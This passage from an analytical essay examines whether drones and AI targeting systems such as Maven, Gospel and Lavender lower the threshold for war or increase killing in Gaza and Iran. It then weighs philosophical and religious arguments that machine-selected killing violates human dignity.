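Readers expected the fewest military casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They also supported drone attacks more than ground attacks for all four purposes, and more than attacks by piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. That exception fits poorly with Beauchamp and Savulescu's argument. The differences were small, however. On a four-point scale, average support slipped from just below "somewhat approve" towards "somewhat disapprove" as the risk to soldiers rose. The effect of drones on support was roughly as large as the difference between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones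 could tip a closely divided public towards war but would probably not make an unpopular war popular.

Walsh's later work with McDonald showed that even this may be an overstatement. Governments may choose drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, so people who read about different weapons may imagine different kinds of conflict. To prevent this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, told people in three new experiments that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support no longer differed between the two. FORRT's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, records this as a failed replication. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of drones has little effect of its own on American opinion, at least when people read a single short story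 and hear no politician argue for the war.

These experiments concern the risk to soldiers, but the promise of few civilian deaths seems to matter more. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) reports an experiment on a US sample that randomly varied a strike's expected civilian casualties, its effectiveness and the type of weapon. Expected civilian casualties had the strongest influence on support, though people also reacted to the type of weapon. Cyber operations received the most support, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, an article on the same study. It argues that this gives states an incentive to rely on weapons the public will tolerate. The finding on civilian casualties supports the step in the moral hazard argument that matters most for AI targeting, which is that a leader who can credibly promise few civilian deaths should meet less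 resistance. A survey of the public cannot show whether that leader would then order a strike they would otherwise have rejected.

There is less research on autonomous weapons, and its findings are mixed. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of how rivals respond to one another, in which major powers confront each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or increasing its political benefits. Each of these effects would make the United States' competitors slightly more likely to attack, but none is certain to occur. Better weapons can also deter an attack by making a promise to defend the third country more credible. In a separate test of Russian public opinion, also reported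 in the dissertation, robotic weapons had no significant effect on support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence.

The Russian result is useful because almost all other experiments had American participants. The cross-national study *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that earlier work also relied heavily on scenarios with "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval.

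### Wargames with officers

Leaders and officers might react differently from the public, and they have more influence on the decision to use force. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) put 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis. A fictional state, Katunia, had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. The scenario was identical for every team, except that four teams were told the aircraft was an unarmed drone and three were told it had carried a crew of four, who had all died.

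All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike on Katunia, while none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force, and some players joked about sending Katunia a bill. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel on one of the other teams declared that "the gloves are off". Seven games are very few, and Lin-Greenberg treats them mainly as evidence of how officers reason. Still, if the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. In a survey of 158 US officers, responses were also milder when a drone was lost than when a crewed aircraft was, even if the pilot survived.

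Real incidents follow the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with people aboard, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump said that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack.

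The wargames tested retaliation, which is a different decision from starting a conflict. They show that losing a machine gives leaders less reason to escalate, an advantage of remote weapons that Kaag and Kreps did not consider. This advantage does not apply when the attacker's machines kill people on the other side. It also has a drawback, because players in another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone than a crewed aircraft, expecting a mild response.

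Lin-Greenberg told MIT News in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that drones increase "the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force", but the resulting clashes have not necessarily escalated. Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, describes this pattern as "more but milder conflicts", as quoted in Schleusener's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*. Brunstetter and Braun predicted something close to this.

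Whether more frequent but milder conflicts cause less harm overall depends mostly on the rare large wars. Imagine a region that can expect, every few decades, one major war that kills 10,000 civilians and four limited campaigns that kill 200 each. If drones triple the number of limited campaigns, they add 1,600 deaths. The region is still better off if drones also cut the chance of the major war by a fifth, which saves an expected 2,000 lives, but worse off if they cut it by only a tenth, which saves an expected 1,000. Nobody can measure the chance of a major war accurately enough to tell these cases apart, and a limited campaign that unexpectedly grew into a large war would greatly change the result.

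### The 2026 war with Iran

The US war with Iran is the obvious case to examine, since Maven supported it from the first day. CNA's *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war* makes the clearest argument that AI lowered the threshold for using force. Marc Gustafson, a former head of the White House Situation Room, and Justin Kosslyn, a former Google product director, write that US planners had always assumed success against Iran would require ground forces and lead to American deaths. In their account, AI then raised hopes of fighting a major adversary from a distance, and detailed AI-generated target packages could have made the war look quick and low-risk. They conclude that AI has "made it easier to start a war" but has not been enough to win one.

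O'Connor's analysis of 26 November 2026 describes a similar faith in the technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January, just over a month before the attack. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Admiral Cooper was reporting that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to sources cited by Axios. Iran was still fighting in late November, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's midterm defeats.

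All this fits the moral hazard argument, especially the version in which leaders underestimate the losses, but it mainly shows that US leaders expected too much of the campaign once they had chosen it. Gustafson and Kosslyn write that AI "could have" created an impression of low risk, which is an informed guess about what decision-makers thought. O'Connor's sources discuss how the systems performed and how leaders measured success. Neither account contains a memo, a briefing or a participant's testimony showing that AI changed anyone's mind about attacking.

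The war with Iran also had many other possible causes. The United States and Israel had already attacked Iran in June 2025, and planners had long considered force against its nuclear programme or its government. Israel had its own reasons for war and fought alongside the United States. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era in battlefield AI?* describes the official justifications as "shifting", which makes it harder to say which aim the leaders thought AI would make easy to achieve.

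Confidence in bombing is also older than AI. NATO fought Yugoslavia from the air in 1999. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) presents Iran as another failure of strategic air power, this time in a campaign that used AI. O'Connor compares Cooper's shortage of targets to remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. A president who believed in air power might have ordered the same attack with older software, though perhaps with fewer targets on the first day.

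AI may well have contributed to the decision to attack, but the public evidence does not show that it was decisive. The most useful evidence would be the options that officials gave Trump before the attack, with their estimates of American deaths, civilian deaths and the length of the war. If those estimates had fallen sharply since earlier plans, and officials credited AI for the drop, the case that AI created a moral hazard would be much stronger.

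### AI that advises on going to war

AI could also influence the decision more directly, by advising leaders. Moral hazard can operate even if leaders estimate a war's losses correctly, because the weapons really do reduce the losses they face, whereas advice changes their estimates. A good forecast might therefore prevent a war by revealing losses that leaders had overlooked, while a bad one might encourage a war without making it any less dangerous. If Maven's target packages did make the Iran war look easy, they had the effect of such advice, although they were meant to help staff choose targets.

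*Computer says war*, the introduction to a collection of articles on the subject, identifies two ways AI could enter decisions to use force. It could help leaders decide, or it could carry out automated self-defence, responding to an attack by itself and possibly committing a state to fighting before any leader has considered it.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines decision support using the just war tradition, a body of moral thinking about when war is permissible. One of its principles forbids war without a reasonable prospect of success. AI might seem better than people at judging that prospect, because it has no grievances of its own. Governments habitually overestimate their chances, and anger and groupthink (a group's pressure on its members to agree) have helped cause reckless wars. In 2022, both Russian and Western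 experts widely predicted that Russia would quickly overwhelm Ukraine.

Renic doubts that AI would improve decisions about using force, partly because wars have no common measure of success. For Ukraine, success might mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each has a different probability. Morale, will and luck are also hard to measure, so a system may give too much weight to what it can count, as US officials did with enemy bodies in Vietnam. Renic argues that AI would surely have predicted NATO's swift military victory in Libya in 2011. That prediction would have been correct, but it would not have covered the country's political collapse afterwards. Renic also warns of action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing, which a screen full of recommended actions could reinforce. Renic proposes keeping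 time for political, legal and moral argument, even when the software could give an answer at once.

The Vietnam and Libya examples are weaker evidence against AI than they seem, since people made those mistakes without it. They show which questions leaders tend not to ask, and a leader could put those questions to an AI system as easily as to a general. Renic's point about confidence is harder to answer. An adviser who says a war will probably go well is likely to be asked how they know, but leaders may be less inclined to question a precise percentage from a system that few people in the room understand.

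## Does faster targeting lead to more killing within a war?

An air force can bomb only as fast as its staff can find targets. Analysts have to identify each building or person, work out the location and prepare a file for a commander to approve. They keep the finished files in a "target bank". If the bank holds S targets, aircraft strike a targets a day and staff add g a day, the bank lasts S ÷ (a − g) days. With 1,500 targets, 150 strikes a day and 10 additions a day, it is empty after about 11 days. If software raises the additions to 100 a day, the same bank lasts 30 days. At 150 additions a day it never runs out, so a shortage of targets would not stop the bombing.

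### Gospel and the target shortage in Gaza

Israel's air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of war in 2014 and after ten days in 2021, according to intelligence officers interviewed for *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. In 2019 the military created a division of several hundred people to produce targets faster with AI. Its best-known system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), combines intelligence from many sources and recommends buildings to attack.

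Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that Israel had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 a new system produced 100 a day. The Conversation and many others have repeated this contrast, but it probably exaggerates how much the system changed. In the war that began in 2008, Israel struck 3,400 targets in 22 days. Preparing that many at 50 a year would have taken 68 years, so Kochavi was presumably describing quiet periods or a narrow class of target. More usefully, the official in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post in 2023 that the military could now generate targets faster than it attacked them.

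+972 Magazine collected the number of targets struck in each campaign. The last column divides it by the number of days.

| Campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Israel already had the new system in 2021, yet it struck targets no faster than in 2008 or 2012. The pace tripled only after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Bombing was fastest in the first five days, at about 540 targets a day, and slowed to about 410 a day over the next 30. Half of the early targets were what the military calls "power targets", such as tower blocks and public buildings. Intelligence sources said Israel attacks these mainly so that civilians will put pressure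 on Hamas. The air force said that every attack had a legitimate military target.

AI seems to have mattered most for how long Israel could keep up the pace of its strikes. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that the air force used up much of its pre-war bank of targets within days. Commanders then pressed intelligence officers, who used AI on a vast scale to find more. In 2021, Israel had run short of targets after ten days of strikes at a third of that pace.

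### Lavender and the people it marked

Unlike Gospel, which recommends buildings, Lavender marks people. Six unnamed intelligence officers described the system in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

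A senior officer, B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold produces more names, but the software rates the added people as less likely to be militants, so errors should rise along with the number of targets. B. recalled that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. According to the sources, the military then let officers act on Lavender's output without examining the intelligence behind it. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, whereas spending an hour on each would take roughly 18 working years.

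If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The real number could be higher, because affiliation with Hamas is a looser test than membership of its armed wing, and because the threshold kept changing. B. said the most common mistake was to bomb a son, brother or stranger to whom the intended target had given his phone.

Even so, strikes on correctly identified militants were probably a greater danger to civilians than mistaken identity. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and two sources said that officers were then allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. If 1,000 such strikes each killed the marked man and five civilians in the house, and 100 of the marked men were themselves civilians, the strikes would kill 5,100 civilians. A list with no errors would prevent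 the 100 mistaken strikes and save 600 of those civilians, but the other 4,500 would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants.

### The Israeli military's reply

In a reply to the Guardian, Israel's military, the IDF, denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF said that analysts must verify each target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike separately. It also rejected the claim that Israel had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

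The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained a recording, the officer described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said staff rank the results and set a threshold. The officer also stressed that people make the final decisions.

Kingsley's findings on verification lie between the two accounts. At least eight officers said that practice varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's armed wing, while three officers said that in other units an entry in Lavender was enough. The military told the newspaper that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. So 20-second checks probably did happen, but outsiders cannot tell how common they were. *The Israel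 Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and adds that nobody can fully test the reports without access to the systems.

There is less dispute about the volume of targets. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. In November 2023, the military said that Gospel produced targets "at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official promised minimal harm to non-combatants.

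Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that Israel had used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. One person or vehicle can be detected many times, so this figure can't be compared with the number of targets struck. In 2025, +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* described attacks on commanders hiding underground. When officers knew only roughly where a commander was, they would bomb an area tens or even hundreds of metres across, bringing down several apartment buildings at a time. Software that pinpointed the commander might have reduced the deaths from these attacks.

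### The break-even test in Gaza

The break-even condition for wars also applies to strikes within a war. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, Israel struck 2.4 to 2.8 times as many targets as in all of the 2014 war. Deaths per target would have had to fall by about 60% for total deaths to stay the same as in 2014.

More Palestinians died per target in the 2023 Gaza war than in the 2014 one. A UN inquiry counted 2,251 Palestinian deaths in 2014, or about 0.4 per target. By 11 November 2023 the toll was 11,078, or 0.74 per target. The total was almost five times as high because Israel struck more targets and more people died per target. Both tolls include fighters and people who died in ground combat, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large to support the promise of minimal harm.

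AI did not necessarily make each strike deadlier, because Israel had also let officers put more civilians at risk, largely stopped firing warning shots at roofs and dropped many one-ton bombs. By November it was running short of the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. Three of +972 Magazine's sources said that the military deliberately used unguided bombs on junior militants to save the expensive ones. Faster targeting contributed to this, because hitting more targets used up the precise weapons sooner.

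### Counting the strikes on Iran

Published totals for the 2026 campaign against Iran range from 4,000 to 19,000, mostly because sources count different things. The clearest series comes from US Central Command (CENTCOM) and covers only targets struck by US forces. Defense One (2026) reported more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, which began on 28 February. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 for the first 13 days, and later editions cover the first 29 days and the period to 6 April.

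| Period ending | US targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 12 March | about 6,000 | about 420 |
| 28 March | more than 11,000 | about 310 |
| 6 April | more than 13,000 | about 220 |

Some outlets reported the number of targets as the number of strikes, although one target can require several strikes. Defense One's *Hegseth declares ‘decisive military victory’ in Iran* (2026), for instance, reports more than 13,000 "strikes", but General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said "targets".

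The size of Israel's separate campaign depends heavily on the unit counted. i24NEWS's *Over 18,000 bombs and 4,000 targets hit* reports that the Israeli air force hit about 4,000 targets at 10,800 individual points with more than 18,000 bombs. JNS's *IDF conducted 10,800 strikes, dropped 18,000 munitions during ‘Roaring Lion’* (2026) reports the same 10,800 points as airstrikes. JNS's later *The numbers behind ‘Operation Roaring Lion’* counts 19,000 Israeli munitions and 17,000 from the US Air Force, but leaves out missiles launched from ships. The best combined figure for the period up to the April ceasefire is therefore about 17,000 targets, or slightly fewer if both countries hit some of the same ones.

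Planners had done much of the preparation for the first day's attack well in advance, although the figure for that day is the one people most often cite as proof of AI's speed. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes Caine as saying the opening attack was the result of "months and in some cases years" of planning against those targets. Maven may still have made possible the hurried final review, which missed the school in Minab.

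AI's effect on the supply of targets is easier to see in those that appeared during the fighting. The Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War* quotes Caine as saying that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 had emerged in real time. That is over 100 a day, though there is no public figure for how many of those targets staff would have found and attacked without AI.

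The daily number fell steadily, so the ability to generate targets cannot have been the main limit on bombing. CENTCOM reportedly claimed to generate 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, 13 hours would have produced enough targets for the whole campaign, yet by July Admiral Cooper was reporting that the list was mostly exhausted. The hourly figure may count every object the software detected, including repeated sightings of the same launcher and objects not worth bombing.

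The number of civilians killed per target also varies between wars. Reports put civilian deaths in Iran at around 1,700, or about 0.1 for each of the 17,000 targets. In Gaza, the figure was above 0.5, even after subtracting the highest Israeli estimate of militants killed from the death toll. US targets in Iran were largely missile stores, air defences, ships and command posts, while Israel was bombing family homes in Gaza, one of the most crowded places in the world.

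### Warification

Bombing can also expand because armed forces widen their idea of what counts as a target. The lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett call this "warification", which they define as a process in which activities, places and technologies not traditionally associated with armed conflict come to be treated as legitimate parts of it. They summarise the argument in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026).

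Targeting software searches data for associations and unusual behaviour, so it can flag a vehicle that moves oddly or a building that suspected militants share with civilians. Officials describe the system as precise, which makes its output seem neutral and so harder to challenge. Lawyers and commanders then ask whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, but they may not first do the slower work of verifying the target and looking for ways to spare people. Dorsey and Moffett expect "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets".

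Gaza fits this description in some respects. Kingsley reports that military targets came to include lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas funds. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that Lavender's training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry whom the source did not regard as militants. Software trained on their data would also mark other people who communicate like them. But commanders had already decided to attack Hamas members of every rank, and one military spokesman said in the first days of the war that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Nobody has shown that commanders made that decision because they thought the software was precise.

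The evidence from Iran is weaker. Dorsey and Moffett ask why so many civilians died if the systems are precise, but a large campaign can kill many people without any change in who counts as a target. To show warification there, researchers would need to find categories on the US target list that were not on lists from earlier plans.

### Systematic killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue against the claim that machines would fight more humanely because they feel no fear or anger. They say that some of the worst atrocities in history were calm and methodical. In their view, systematic killing makes it easier to treat victims as items to process and weakens the killers' sense that they are making a moral choice. They argue that autonomous weapons would reproduce both effects and sometimes intensify them.

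Lavender leaves the decision to people, but officers' accounts of using it resemble what Renic and Schwarz describe. The officers spoke of "garbage targets", and one said that mistakes "were treated statistically". Another added 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He only later thought of this as a serious decision.

B. also gave the best argument for the other side when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Several of his colleagues described a desire for revenge in the army at the time. If they are right, the procedure did little to restrain that anger, because angry people had already set the rules it followed. A dispassionate system could restrain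 soldiers who want to break strict rules, but it offers no protection when the rules are permissive.

### Rules, ammunition and political aims

Defenders of AI targeting can reply that commanders and politicians decide how much to bomb. The order of events in Gaza supports this reply. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, Israel's military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to attack the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers could often approve a strike only if they concluded that it would harm no civilians, and the limit was rarely as high as ten. On 8 October, the leadership set a limit of 500 civilians a day that all strikes together could endanger, and two days later it removed that limit. The leadership made all these decisions before officers received permission to rely on Lavender.

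Bombing also slowed while the software remained available. From November 2023, Israel tightened some of its rules and began to save ammunition. It had fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined, so the weekly average fell by about 80% or more. B. recalled that when the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant dropped from 15 to five, attacks became "really difficult", because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. It had also become harder to link a man to an address, because most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and most people had fled.

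But the order of 7 October would have had much less effect without software. Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, and finding tens of thousands of them by the old method, one file at a time, would have taken years. Automation let Israel find the many targets that its permissive rules led it to seek. In 2021 it had the technology but not the permissive rules, and the pace of strikes stayed normal. The harm seems to come from the combination, so limits on either could reduce it.

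### Whether speed shortens wars

A fast campaign might still save lives if it ends the war early. Tripling the number of daily strikes does no more total harm if the fighting lasts a third as long and each strike does the same damage. Speed can also protect the attacker's own civilians. Israel said it had destroyed or disabled about 60% of Iran's 470 missile launchers by the 20th day, according to Ynetnews' *Day 20*. Iran fired more than 100 missiles at Israel in the first two days, then only a handful a day. The strikes on launchers may explain that drop, though Iran may also have been saving its missiles. Air defences cannot explain it, since they intercept missiles only after launch.

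The war did not end quickly. Hegseth declared a "decisive military victory" on 8 April, the first day of a ceasefire, and the Pentagon later said that the operation had ended on 5 May (LaPorta, 2026, *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*). On 8 June, Israel bombed Iran again after Iran fired 11 missiles (Ben Kimon and Ben Ari, 2026, *60 Days After the Ceasefire*). By 23 July, US forces had completed 13 consecutive nights of strikes (Singh, 2026, *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran*), and the fighting was still going on in late November. A slower campaign might have lasted even longer, but the war was not short enough to offset its fast early pace. Iran had lost most of its air defences and much of its navy by April, but its leaders chose to keep fighting.

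## Does leaving the choice of whom to kill to a machine violate human dignity?

Many philosophers, lawyers and religious leaders would object to an autonomous weapon even if it killed only enemy fighters, because they believe that letting a machine choose whom to kill wrongs the person who dies. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN expert on unlawful killings, distinguishes whether machines can choose targets properly from whether they should, two questions that people often confuse. He expected machines to comply with the law of war in more situations as technology advanced, but concluded that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even where machines target better than people.

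The dignity argument appeals to campaigners because, unlike complaints about accuracy, it doesn't weaken when the software improves. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) argue that the case for a ban should put dignity first. But dignity must then count against a weapon that saves lives, not only against one that kills the wrong people.

### What dignity means here

In this debate, "dignity" means a worth that every person has simply as a person, and that forbids others to treat them as a mere object. This differs from the everyday idea of a dignified death as a peaceful one, which is rare in war whether a human or a machine does the killing. The debate's idea of dignity comes mainly from Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat one another merely as means. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, describes dignity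 as a high moral status that restricts both what others may do to someone and the attitudes they may take. People keep this status when they join an army, so the argument covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

Dignity in this sense cannot forbid all killing in war, or it would be an argument for pacifism. Its defenders therefore have to find something wrong with how a machine selects its victims that is absent when a soldier kills the same person.

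A hypothetical case helps to isolate it. An enemy soldier is asleep in a farmhouse with nobody else nearby. He is a lawful target, and he dies instantly in one of three ways:

- **The missile.** An analyst traces his radio, studies the house for a day and passes on its coordinates. An officer orders the strike.
- **The list.** Software ranks 300 suspected fighters, and he comes 40th. An officer looks at his entry for 20 seconds and approves the strike.
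- **The drone.** An officer launches a drone to attack any enemy soldier it detects within a certain area over the next hour. It detects him and attacks.

Accuracy, the victim's pain and harm to civilians are the same in each case. If one death violates his dignity and another does not, the difference must lie in how he became the target.

### Nobody to appeal to

Heyns's argument concerns what the victim loses when an algorithm decides:

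1. Dignity entitles a person to have another human being, who could decide otherwise, consider whether they should die.
2. An algorithm treats the person as an example of a type of target and cannot respond to their humanity.
3. Someone who dies by an algorithm's decision therefore had no human being to appeal to, and the death violates their dignity even if a human would have chosen the same target.

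The sleeping soldier cannot appeal to anyone, whether a missile or a drone kills him. If the argument is about a real chance to plead, it counts against the missile as much as the drone. It makes more sense as a claim about consideration, since before the missile strike somebody thought about this man and could have decided to leave him alone.

Even so, the argument sets a stricter standard than the law of war does. As Heyns acknowledges, commanders may attack people because they belong to a category, such as enemy soldiers, whereas police who use deadly force must identify a particular person who poses an immediate threat. The argument is therefore easier to make about policing, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes Heyns calling robotic force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Some states have since applied the same reasoning to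 war in the CCW talks. But a soldier who shoots at a distant enemy because of his uniform does not consider him as an individual either, and few people think this alone violates the enemy's dignity.

### Understanding what a life is

The philosopher Peter Asaro is more concerned with who, or what, makes the decision. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force by itself. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

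1. Only someone who can grasp what a human life is may decide to end one.
2. Machines cannot grasp this.
3. So people must not hand the decision to a machine.

Human Rights Watch similarly argues that machines cannot understand the value of life because they are not living beings, and that algorithms "reduce people to data points". Language models already write fluently about the value of life, so the first claim must be about understanding rather than the ability to produce suitable words. Whether a machine could ever have that understanding is an open question in the philosophy of mind. The fact that machines are not alive does not settle the question unless only living things can understand.

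The first premise is ambiguous, however AI develops. It could require that the decision-maker is *able* to appreciate the value of a life, or that they actually *do* so before killing. The officer who spends 20 seconds on a list entry and the officer who launches the drone both have the ability, so if ability is enough, all three deaths may meet the requirement. If the officer has to reflect on the life they are about to end, the drone killing does not meet it, but neither does the 20-second approval or a good deal of ordinary killing by frightened or exhausted soldiers.

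The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* makes the related suggestion that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it also seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. But if a hospital with ten doses of a drug and 50 patients held a lottery, most people would find that fair, even though a random draw would settle who lives. The lottery is respectful because people chose it for reasons they could give to every patient, including those who lose. An officer might likewise say that they chose the drone's rules for reasons they could defend. The difference is that all the patients benefit from a fair procedure for handing out the drug, while the man in the farmhouse gains nothing from a fair procedure for killing him.

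### Respect between enemies

The philosopher Robert Sparrow builds on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*, which held that even in war, whatever one person deliberately does to another must be aimed at them as a person. In outline, Sparrow argues:

1. Respect for an enemy requires a relation between two persons, in which the attacker recognises the other as a human being and acknowledges the facts that make them a legitimate target, such as being a combatant who has not surrendered.
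2. When an autonomous weapon picks the target, nobody has decided that this particular person should die, so no such relation exists.
3. The attack is therefore disrespectful, however reliably the weapon tells soldiers from civilians.

Sparrow himself recognises that the argument's main weakness is that it treats the machine as the killer. Today's machines are not moral agents, so it may be more accurate to call the drone a tool with which the officer kills. The relation would then hold between the officer and whoever the drone finds. The officer does not know who that will be, but neither does someone who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away.

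Sparrow therefore offers a second version, which accepts that the drone is a tool and objects to what its use expresses. Soldiers may kill an enemy in horrible ways, yet they commit a war crime if they mutilate the body afterwards. Mutilation does the dead person no further physical harm, but it is wrong because it shows contempt for their humanity. Convention partly determines which acts show contempt. According to Sparrow, most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses deep disrespect for the value of a life, and this shared understanding helps to make it disrespectful.

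Kahn, who otherwise criticises the dignity argument, illustrates that feeling well. Few people would mind if a university sent an autonomous robot to clear disease-carrying vermin from a derelict building. Using such a robot against human beings looks like treating them as vermin, even if it makes no mistakes.

Sparrow admits that an argument from convention is weaker than many critics of autonomous weapons would like. It also depends on public opinion, which researchers can measure.

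### Pope Leo's encyclical

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical (an authoritative letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Leo writes that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. His argument combines Asaro's concern with the decision-maker and Sparrow's concern with the relation between persons.

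According to USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary by the US Catholic bishops, the Pope sets three requirements for the use of force:

- A human being must be accountable, within a clear chain of responsibility.
- Lethal decisions must stay under responsible human control.
- The international community must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

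Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Pope Leo's call for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" and his rejection of delegation to "opaque or automated processes". Human Rights Watch presents this as continuing the Church's established position, which Pope Francis defended in 2024.

The word "opaque" extends the rule beyond autonomous weapons. If the officer in the farmhouse case cannot tell why the software ranked the soldier 40th, the process is opaque even though a person approves the strike. "Self-aware" control also seems to require more than quickly clicking to approve. The drone plainly violates the rule, and so does the list unless the officer understands and examines the recommendation.

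The missile satisfies Leo's rule on control, but he warns that any technology that makes it easier to attack "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict. That would apply to cruise missiles, bombers and much artillery. He also writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable", so a strike that satisfies his rule can still be wrong.

Leo's argument from the nature of moral judgement to a ban on delegation is open to dispute. An officer could agree that killing requires conscience and claim to have exercised it before launching the drone, when choosing its area, time limit and permitted targets. The ban follows only if exercising conscience means considering each victim, or at least each attack, and not just the general rule under which people are killed.

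### Shells, mines and missiles

Armies have long killed people without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew fires at a grid reference, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. According to the parity objection, if these weapons do not violate dignity, autonomous weapons do not either. Renic and Schwarz's worry about systematic killing arguably also applies to a gunner who never sees where the shells land.

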